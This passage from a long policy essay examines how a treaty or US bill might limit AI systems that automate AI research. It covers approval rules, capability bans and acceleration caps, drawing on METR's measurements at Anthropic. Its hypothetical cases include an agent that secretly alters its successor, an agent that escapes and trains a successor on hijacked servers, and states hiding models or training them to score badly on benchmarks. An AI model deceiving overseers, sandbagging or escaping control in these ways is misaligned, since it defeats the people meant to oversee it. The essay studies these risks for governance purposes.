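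During 2025 a group of government experts held several readings of a draft text. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, they paid particular attention to how to characterise the weapons, for which states had no agreed definition, and to the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment".

That phrase leaves open much the same question as "approval" does. A commander can exercise judgment hours before a weapon fires, by launching a drone to search an area for anything matching a description. Her order is the military equivalent of a standing approval. "Control" suggests that she can still intervene when the drone finds something, and "context-appropriate" allows the answer to vary by situation.

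The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters.

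The phrase is only partly to blame. Governments that don't want to limit a weapon will find fault with any wording, and under a consensus rule any one of them can block it. The comparison is still discouraging for AI research, because weapons are in some ways the easier subject. An attack has a target and a moment of firing, so negotiators can ask what a person knew and could do at that moment, whereas research has no such moment unless the treaty names one. There is also less time, because OpenAI wants its automated AI researcher by March 2028, and if the experts take their full two years they won't finish until late that year.

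The nuclear principle was easier to agree on, partly because it covers a single decision. Governments probably also gave up little by agreeing to it, since handing launch authority to a machine would frighten the government that did it as much as its enemies. Supporters and critics of an approval rule disagree mainly about how far self-improvement resembles nuclear launch in that respect.

### The case for a short rule

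The essay on the OECD site gives the best argument for the approval wording by comparing two of the Beijing red lines. Negotiators would struggle to define "power-seeking", since a system that gathers computing power for a harmless task might qualify. Copying or improving without approval is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. The essay also recommends marking what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. Under that method, cases 1 and 5 already mark the two ends, and the difficulties with cases 2, 3 and 4 would be left to annexes and later meetings. It is also useful to have a ban that a head of government can understand and repeat, and a treaty with a long list of exceptions might never be signed.

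Supporters can also point out that people in both rival countries already talk this way. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from a conference held in China, includes a commitment to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, collected similar remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including one about making sure that mankind can "press the stop button". At the 2025 conference Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control, as aisafetychina's *Special Edition* reported. The American evidence is weaker, because Khanna is an opposition congressman and President Trump has said that AI needs no guardrail beyond a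 strong and smart president.

The approval rule works best against agents that act without anyone's permission. Nobody can have explicitly approved a change that nobody knew about, or a training run on stolen computing power. Governments also have their own reasons to prevent such actions. Khanna argues that China doesn't want to lose control of its models either, and that as a more closed society it has more to fear from self-improving AI. If he is right, a state would try to keep a promise to stop rogue agents even if nobody checked, and failures would come from weak security much more often than from cheating.

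This argument seems too hopeful if supporters extend it to case 3 and claim that no government would order a loop it could not steer. A government that feared falling behind might order one, believing that being able to switch it off was enough. Its lawyers could also argue that a human had approved every step in advance.

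## What would a ban on AI systems able to automate AI research forbid?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban AI systems with certain capabilities, including the ability to automate AI research, even with government approval. This is a capability-based ban, so it would apply whether or not anyone used those capabilities. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the bill in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. It was still in committee in November and would be a domestic law, but a treaty could borrow its wording.

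### The six traits

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence. According to AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill defines this as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold for that pause at 10^25 operations used to train a model.

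Superintelligence in this sense is still theoretical, so the bill's separate ban on precursors would matter first. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, quotes that ban in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. A system that displays any of the six would be illegal.

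Casar and the press have described the others. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), from Hong Kong, adds unauthorised cyberattacks, evading shutdown commands and recursive self-improvement. That makes six if modifying the system's own functions and recursive self-improvement are the same item, which seems likely.

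"Could lead to" specifies no probability or time limit, and almost any advance, such as a longer memory or better reasoning, could lead to superintelligence. If the six traits are only examples, a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers a seventh. A complete list would at least show developers what they must avoid, and "could lead to" would only explain why those traits are on it. A treaty would need the complete list, since governments would not sign a ban that a rival could extend by argument.

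The word "capacity" in the first trait makes actual use irrelevant. A model that only answers customers' questions about their phone bills would be illegal if it could do AI research well enough. Because of the "or", the trait also covers a system that automates no job completely but could "greatly accelerate" the whole process.

### Owning the system is the offence

According to Schlangen, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system. Deployment includes internal use, so a laboratory couldn't keep a banned model for its own researchers and sell the public a weaker one. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If one of those models turned out to have one of the banned traits, every university and hobbyist with a copy would possess a banned system.

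*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page outline that Sanders and Casar wrote before introducing the bill, mentions only developing and deploying superintelligence and leaves out the precursor traits. A reader of the outline would therefore not learn that the bill has a strict rule on AI-driven AI research. The outline also defines superintelligence more broadly, as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By the time Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they were describing it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

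The criminal penalties don't require intent. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that company decision-makers, and individuals outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for a reckless violation. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing about a serious and unjustified risk and taking it anyway. It could therefore be enough for a prosecutor to show that an executive knew the next model might have a banned trait and still trained it. Every leading laboratory tests its models for some of these abilities, so its executives would find it hard to claim ignorance.

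Employees who make no decisions would face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to HK01. A company could lose its assets. It could also be forced to dissolve and lose its charter, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

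### Would the ban bind the government itself?

These penalties suit companies and individuals, but nobody can dissolve the Department of Energy or cancel its charter for a breach. American courts also presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government unless Congress indicates otherwise, and Schlangen describes the ban as one on what a "person" may do. A federal programme might therefore be exempt unless another clause covers it. Its contractors and the laboratories that own the models would still be companies subject to the ban, so a government that wanted to run case 3, the state-ordered loop with no human decisions, would probably have to build much of it in-house.

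A treaty would avoid this problem because it binds states directly. But the treaty the bill envisages is narrower than the bill. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere. According to Roll Call, the AI department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Both descriptions mention superintelligence but not the precursor traits.

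The difference matters a great deal for self-improvement, because a state that had promised only not to build superintelligence could legally run the loop in case 3 until its last generation was superintelligent. The promise would be worth little, since the loop is one of the main ways people expect superintelligence to arrive. The sponsors apparently accept this reasoning at home, or they would have had no need to ban precursors. A treaty would have to include the traits too if it is to do the same job.

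Casar also wants American rules before any agreement with China. In an interview that aired on 14 September, WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he argued that domestic limits would show that the United States was serious. He also said that Chinese models currently train on American ones, so strict American rules and export controls would slow dangerous development everywhere. Those measures could cause some delay, but they wouldn't stop a Chinese laboratory whose own agents could already do the research.

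Casar cited the nuclear non-proliferation agreements of the Cold War as a precedent. They fit his plan badly, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let both superpowers keep their weapons, while his bill would have the United States give up its most capable research systems before negotiating. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Their objection seems fair on this point, because a country that has already destroyed its banned systems has less to offer in exchange for the other side destroying theirs.

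### Does the bill outlaw models already in use?

Schlangen argues that, on its sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the systems that leading laboratories are developing now. In their press release of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors wrote that AI models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. Schlangen allows that people could debate whether the speed-up that METR recently estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but he points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

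His reading of "automate" is not the only one. The trait refers to automating "the process" of AI research and development, which could mean all of it, from choosing the question to judging the answer. No public evidence shows that current models can do that, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fell well short of it. A court would also give the statute's words much more weight than a press release.

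The phrase "greatly accelerate" poses a harder problem for the sponsors because AI can greatly accelerate research without doing the whole job. A prosecutor could quote to a jury Anthropic's declaration that it had met its threshold for a doubled pace of progress, even though the company based that declaration on models it expects to build.

Sanders and Casar may not regard any of this as a flaw. Casar said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities, including the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The word "halt" suggests he thinks current models have this capacity or are close to it. Yet he also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Tom's Guide likewise reported that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

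These positions are consistent only if developers can remove a dangerous ability and leave the rest of the model useful. The department would supervise such removals. The sponsors' examples of dangerous abilities are subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. The ability to do AI research looks much harder to remove, because it consists largely of writing code, reading papers, running statistics and planning experiments, all of which customers pay for. A developer could train the model to refuse requests about AI research, but the model might still have the ability, and anyone with the weights can often undo the refusals with a little more training.

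Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for any harm they have done. This is less persuasive, because if the harm is irreversible, there is no point in waiting for it. Many countries already punish people for possessing explosives without a licence, even if no one has been harmed, though these laws work partly because people can agree on what an explosive is.

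### Casar's bill on self-improvement alone

According to Schlangen, the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The missing definition causes limited problems in the present bill, because the first trait covers most of what the term would. It would cause more problems in the shorter bill Casar now has in mind.

Early in November Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an NPR interview of 11 November, for the podcast *Machine Gods*, he said that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. He argued that Congress could not let RSI go on "unabated" until people had better control of the situation. Asked how a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. He spoke eight days before Schlangen's article appeared, so he was not replying to it, and his remarks don't resolve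 the difficulty. A short bill that copied the first trait would be as broad as the long one, while one that simply named RSI would need the definition that the long one lacks.

Casar's descriptions of the bill suggest other possible wordings. In the press release he objected to AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told journalists the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which the article explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Under either wording, a ban would depend on who does the work, whereas the bill's ban depends on what a system can do. An engineer using a coding agent would violate neither wording, but she might violate the bill just by having the agent on her company's servers. The bill is considerably wider than the ban on AI working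 without people that its sponsors have described to the public.

The word "unabated" suggests another kind of rule, a limit on speed. So it is hard to say what a short bill would forbid until Casar writes it.

Its prospects have improved since September, when AP reported that the original bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and the next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped to introduce the House version, urged her party to make a pause on advanced AI its priority on the first day of the new session. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends in January. Casar has also cited a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70 percent of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence. A few employees of the companies affected agree,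 among them Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. But President Trump told the United Nations in September that "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", and he can veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require the Republican votes that Casar hopes a shorter bill could win.

### The ban and the five cases

The answers depend on how a court or treaty body interprets the first trait. Today's best models already have it on a broad reading, but on a narrow reading a system has it only if it could run the entire research process or speed it up far more than current models do.

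| Case | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent speeds up training code | Forbidden, because the laboratory owns the agent | Permitted |
| 2. Agents run experiments, people choose what goes in | Forbidden, because the laboratory owns the agents | Permitted until the agents could also do the people's part |
| 3. State-ordered loop with no human decisions | Forbidden, unless governments are exempt | Forbidden, unless governments are exempt |
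| 4. Agent secretly alters its successor | Forbidden, even without the alteration | Forbidden if the agent's ability to deceive counts as a trait |
| 5. Agent trains a successor on its own | Forbidden before the agent escapes | Forbidden before the agent escapes |

What happens in each case hardly affects whether the ban is breached. On the broad reading, the company in case 1 would be in breach even if the engineer left the agent switched off, while another company could lawfully do the same job with a weaker agent. A permit makes no difference either, so the ban would not distinguish sanctioned work from unsanctioned work, or work that people direct from work that they don't.

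In Case 2, the narrow reading would make a laboratory's programme illegal once its agents could replace the people who choose what enters the next model, even if the laboratory kept those people in charge. A laboratory that supervises its agents carefully would be treated the same as one that has replaced its staff. The ban would therefore give laboratories no incentive to keep people in control, which is what the treaty is meant to achieve.

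In case 5, the capability test works better than any rule about approval. An agent cannot be imprisoned or sign a treaty, and once it has escaped there may be nobody left to hold to a promise. Under the capability test, the breach took place when somebody built the agent.

### What the capability test gains

Under a capability test, inspectors would examine the model rather than the history of decisions around it, so nobody would have to prove who initiated the research. An approval rule invites arguments about whether a minister's order covered a particular experiment, or whether a summary written by agents misled the official who gave approval. Those arguments depend on records that the accused state controls.

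A state that owns a system able to run the whole research process could start the loop in case 3 by removing the supervisors, which might take an afternoon. If the treaty banned only the loop, other states would learn of the breach after it had begun, if they learned of it at all. A ban on owning the system also gives them a chance to object earlier, while people are still making the decisions.

Capability is hard to measure, however, because what a model can do depends on the software around it and on how much its user spends on inference. A model that fails a test in March might pass it in June because someone has written better agent software, and every owner of the model would then be in breach even though its weights had not changed.

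The recklessness standard would also discourage companies from measuring their own automation, because prosecutors could use the results against them. Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's count of agent hours would both be evidence, so a sensible lawyer would advise the companies to stop measuring, or at least to stop publishing. To keep the figures available, lawmakers would have to make the measurements compulsory or give some protection to companies that report them.

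### What states would give up

The sponsors invite a comparison with nuclear weapons, which shows the ban's main drawback. A ban on possessing warheads works partly because a warhead is useful only as a weapon or a threat, whereas a system able to automate AI research would be useful for nearly everything else that involves computers, including national science programmes. On the broad reading, a state that accepted the ban would have to destroy its best general-purpose models or hold them below a certain level of skill, and give up the medical research that Casar looks forward to.

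The narrow reading would be much easier to accept now, because it forbids only systems that no laboratory claims to have. It would become harder to accept as models improved, and hardest when a state had the most to gain from cheating. If OpenAI meets its 2028 target for an automated researcher, a treaty on these terms could go from restricting almost nothing to forbidding a leading company's main product within about two years.

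Both readings need a definition of "greatly". Schlangen leaves open whether a doubling would be enough, and a government that wanted to protect a laboratory would argue that it was not. Drafters who kept this criterion would have to replace the word with a number and state the pace of progress they were measuring from.

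## Could a treaty limit how much AI speeds up AI research?

Several AI companies have already written into their safety policies how much acceleration of AI research would worry them. On 24 September 2026, three civil-society groups, AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society, asked governments to turn these limits into a common threshold that independent parties could verify. On 14 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had urged countries to press companies to restrict recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers had worked out how to make it safe, according to Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*. On 7 September, Türk had told the UN Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' fears of an existential risk, Reuters (2026) reported. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) adds that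 he asked the countries where companies develop AI to agree on what the technology must never do.

Türk's call to limit self-improvement, as Brakel reports it, doesn't specify how much to allow. An acceleration threshold would set that amount by capping how much the use of AI may speed up AI progress. Engineers could keep using coding agents, and agents could keep running experiments, as long as the combined effect stayed under the cap.

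The best argument for a cap is that it would directly protect the time people have to check each model before it helps to build another. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a stronger model does more of the research, so the next model arrives sooner and people have less time for those checks.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases its two conditions from the version that took effect in July. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research caused the increase, as opposed to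 extra computing power or other inputs. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in its investigation of Anthropic.)

OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose different measures. The table compares Anthropic's threshold with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), all paraphrased.

| Company and level | Threshold | What it measures |
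|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress runs twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI | Pace of the whole company |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Help to each researcher |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model is a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Ability, or pace |
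| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Pace |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Ability |

A laboratory could therefore be over one company's threshold and well under another's, so governments would have to choose which company's limit to adopt. Google DeepMind's automation level would also have the same difficulties as a capability-based ban, since a model can have an ability that nobody uses.

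Each company decides for itself whether it has reached its threshold, and Anthropic's threshold does not cap its speed. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal by the time it reaches the threshold, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. A treaty that borrowed the number would turn a signal to take more precautions into a speed limit.

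### How much must AI do to double the pace?

Suppose a project takes people 100 days. AI then takes over a share f of the work and does it s times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. The people's part takes 100 × (1 − f) days and the AI's part takes 100 × f/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when AI does a fraction f of the work faster than people would. In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development. If f = 0.26 and the AI works ten times faster than a person, a project that would take people 100 days takes 74 + 2.6 = 76.6 days, which is only 1.3 times as fast. If f = 0.8, it takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast.

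As AI gets faster, the steps left to people soon take up most of the total time. In the first example, even an infinitely fast AI could not cut the project to less than 74 days, a speed-up of 1.35 times. To double the pace, AI must take over at least half the work, or about 56 percent if it works ten times faster than people.

That makes the formula very sensitive to its main assumption, that the time those steps take doesn't change. If AI also helps people finish their 20 days of work in 10, the speed-up at f = 0.8 rises from 3.6 to about 5.6. If checking the agents' output adds 10 days of human review, it falls to 2.6. Both adjustments are realistic, and review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The formula also assumes that people and agents never work at the same time. An engineer who works on something else while an agent runs gets more done than it predicts, and one who waits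 a week for chips to run an experiment gets less done.

A treaty would also have to specify which work f is a share of. In the formula, f is a share of the work as people did it before AI, but Anthropic's figure is a share of the work it does now. Suppose agents account for 26 of every 100 days a project takes today, and they work at ten times human speed. Without AI, the same project would have taken 74 + 260 = 334 days, so the speed-up is 3.3, whereas the formula gives 1.3 if f is 0.26. The 3.3 is probably too high, because agents also do a lot of work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. But since the same share and speed can give either answer, depending on which work the share refers to, a cap on the share of work that AI does would be a poor substitute for a cap on speed.

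### A doubling of what?

Researchers' output is no better a guide. In a July note, METR (2026) found that quite different explanations could account for an eightfold rise in the code output of Anthropic's researchers. If code is of little use without other work, coding may have become at least 23 times faster, while researchers spent the time they saved on other bottlenecks and became 2.75 times as productive. If code can replace most other work, researchers may be spending nearly all their time coding and writing only 4.2 times as much code per hour.

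Cotra works in the opposite direction, from the pace of the whole company back to the individual researcher. Capabilities depend on training compute and on what Anthropic has called "compute multipliers", better algorithms and designs that get more out of the same chips. Suppose that both used to contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra puts the required factor at roughly 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

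Finding better algorithms takes human labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so output grows with the square root of labour when experimental compute is fixed. Doubling output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up good ideas sooner, so she guesses that the necessary boost to labour is now about tenfold. This means every researcher doing ten days' work in a day, which would achieve more than hiring ten times the staff.

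In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, but the agreement adds little support for either figure. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Cotra's estimate also rests on assumptions that she calls very uncertain.

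A clause that forbade AI from "more than doubling the speed of AI research" would therefore mean very different things depending on what the drafters counted. Anthropic's researchers estimate that they passed that point long ago, while the company as a whole may only just have reached it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the company as a whole comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's summary that Anthropic had made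 as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the two years before.

Based on this and other evidence, some of which Anthropic would not let it publish, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its own team disagreed about some of this, and many forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. The blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

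METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not have kept it going for a year. Readers have to take the 80 percent estimate largely on trust because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

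That percentage could determine whether a company complies with a treaty. If progress is running at twice the old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. Anthropic would then comply with a treaty that capped the speed-up *caused by AI* at two times. The same numbers would cross the line in Anthropic's own test, which requires only that the doubling be plausibly due to AI.

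METR lists reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low. It might be too high because the benchmark index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The estimate might be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated the growth of models' effects in the real world. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this, having changed its mind several times as it got more detailed information.

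*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other laboratories' models.

### Could anyone enforce a limit of two?

METR's confidence interval includes values on both sides of the treaty's limit. An accused state could point to 1.5 and its accuser to 2.8, and both would be using the same data, from a company that cooperated for eleven weeks. The parties could agree beforehand on what counts as proof. They might treat the central estimate as binding, or set a lower figure, perhaps 1.5, at which a state must explain itself to the others. Neither rule would improve the measurement, but the parties would know who had to prove what.

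They would also have to agree on the old pace. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, and it isn't obvious when that was. A laboratory that progressed quickly in 2024 would permanently get a high speed limit, its slower rival would get a low one, and a company founded in 2027 would have no earlier rate at all. Chinese negotiators would surely notice if the rule let the leading American companies go fastest. A single baseline for everyone would avoid this, but laboratories that are catching up can copy others' findings, so they may progress very quickly with little help from their own AI.

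Anthropic's record shows how much depends on who is judging. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it leaned on a small staff survey. Anthropic's public August report described the gain from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Anthropic was less confident in the unpublished version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

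METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, after reading METR's findings, thought that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic need not have been dishonest, since a company with an honest estimate of 1.97 and a limit of two will tend to report that it is under the limit. A government with a national programme to protect would do the same with much less hesitation.

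Outside judges would also need access to unreleased models. According to Infobae, Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three such models, all of which finished training between July and October. A state could appear to stay under the cap by keeping its best models out of the data, or by training them to score badly on the benchmarks in the index.

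Even honest publication could help others speed up their own research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on these grounds in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, saying that a detailed account of what drives the speed-up could serve as a "roadmap". He has a commercial interest in secrecy, but the worry is reasonable. A treaty body would have to receive the evidence in confidence, and the public would again have to rely on the judges.

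### Does the loop sustain itself?

Governments care about a doubling mainly because it might lead to much more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the dangerous case as "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This is different from full automation. I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion, but the paper shows that they might not if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

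Their basic model has two feedback loops. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. Call the effect of existing efficiency on new discoveries *a*, meaning the percentage by which the flow of discoveries rises when efficiency rises by one percent. In most industries *a* is well below one, because the easy discoveries come first. The other loop runs through AI itself. A one percent gain in efficiency makes models *c* percent more capable, and a one percent gain in capability raises the flow of discoveries by *b* percent. Progress accelerates by itself only if

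a + (b × c) > 1

If the sum is exactly one, progress continues at a constant exponential rate. Below one, it slows unless people add labour or chips. For example, with invented values of a = 0.3, c = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the sum is 0.7 and progress slows. If better models raised b to 1, the sum would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate without added labour or chips. This could happen with the same people in charge and no other change at the laboratory.

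Cunningham and colleagues then use real data to estimate that the loop sustains itself if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Engineers' reported gains since the launch of coding agents suggest about 9 percent. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain per point compounds to a factor of 2.4, and a 15 percent gain to about 4. By these estimates, the loop is below the threshold but getting stronger, and the researchers don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

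Their calculation dates from September, before METR's assessment, and uses rough reports of how much AI helps engineers. METR's finding probably means that 9 percent is now too low. It doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing, and a laboratory can double its pace without continuing to accelerate. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that the acceleration compounds, in which case, she writes, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

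A cap on pace would not distinguish between these two futures. One laboratory might be working at 2.2 times its old speed with a feedback loop that is about to fade, while another works at 1.4 times with a loop that has just become self-sustaining. A cap between those speeds would ban only the first, though the second is more dangerous. Drafters could reduce this problem by tracking how the speedup changes over time as well as its size, and by making states report the data that Cunningham and colleagues want companies to share. These data include the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the division of research spending between people, data, experiments and inference, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Laboratories could provide most of this without revealing how their methods work.

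### A speed limit and the five cases

The table assumes a cap at twice the pace of progress before AI contributed much, counting only the increase that AI caused.

| Case | Under a cap on AI-caused acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent speeds up training code | Permitted, unless the laboratory's combined gains from AI exceed the cap |
| 2. Agents run experiments, people choose what goes in | Permitted on the same condition, which is harder to meet |
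| 3. State-ordered loop with no human decisions | Forbidden once it runs faster than the cap, permitted below it |
| 4. Agent secretly alters its successor | Permitted, unless the alteration pushes progress past the cap |
| 5. Agent trains a successor on its own | Permitted while it is slow, and nobody would be measuring it |

A speed limit works best against a self-improvement loop ordered by a state. Official approval doesn't change the pace of research, so a government couldn't escape the limit by approving its own programme, as it could if the treaty banned only unsanctioned work. If the purpose of removing people is to go faster, the limit also removes much of the reason to do so. But a government content with 1.9 times the old pace could remove every human decision and still comply with the treaty.

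Meanwhile, a laboratory where people make all the important decisions could break the cap. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with fully autonomous work still contributing less. Thousands of engineers like those in case 1 could together exceed the cap without any of them handing a decision to AI. That outcome makes sense if governments fear speed itself, but it is hard to defend if they fear the loss of human direction.

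A cap on how much AI speeds up AI research would mostly miss secret changes, because an agent could make its successor more loyal to itself, or better at hiding things, without making AI progress any faster. The cap applies regardless of who took the initiative, which helps against a state's own programme but not against an agent acting alone. It would give the people in case 4 more time to examine the successor before it builds the next one, but they would still have to know what to look for.

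An escaped agent with a few hijacked servers would also do AI research much more slowly than any leading laboratory, at least at first. Its training run would not appear in any company's benchmark index, and a state could truthfully report that all its laboratories were under the limit. By the time the agent was fast enough to breach the cap, the world would face more serious problems than the breach.

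## Could a treaty limit computing power and experiments instead?

Counting chips is easier than measuring the pace of research. Agents that do AI research run on chips, and most of their experiments are training runs, which also need chips. A treaty could therefore ration the chips, or the computation done on them, without anyone having to determine who thought of an experiment or who approved it.

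Cotra's assumption that research output grows with the square root of both labour and experimental computing power gives a rough idea of how much a ration would slow research. If agents multiplied a laboratory's labour by 100 and its chips for experiments stayed the same, its output would rise only tenfold. A treaty that then took away three quarters of those chips would halve that output. The ration would slow research more if extra thinking is a poor substitute for running experiments, and less if agents become good at predicting the results.

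### MIRI's draft agreement

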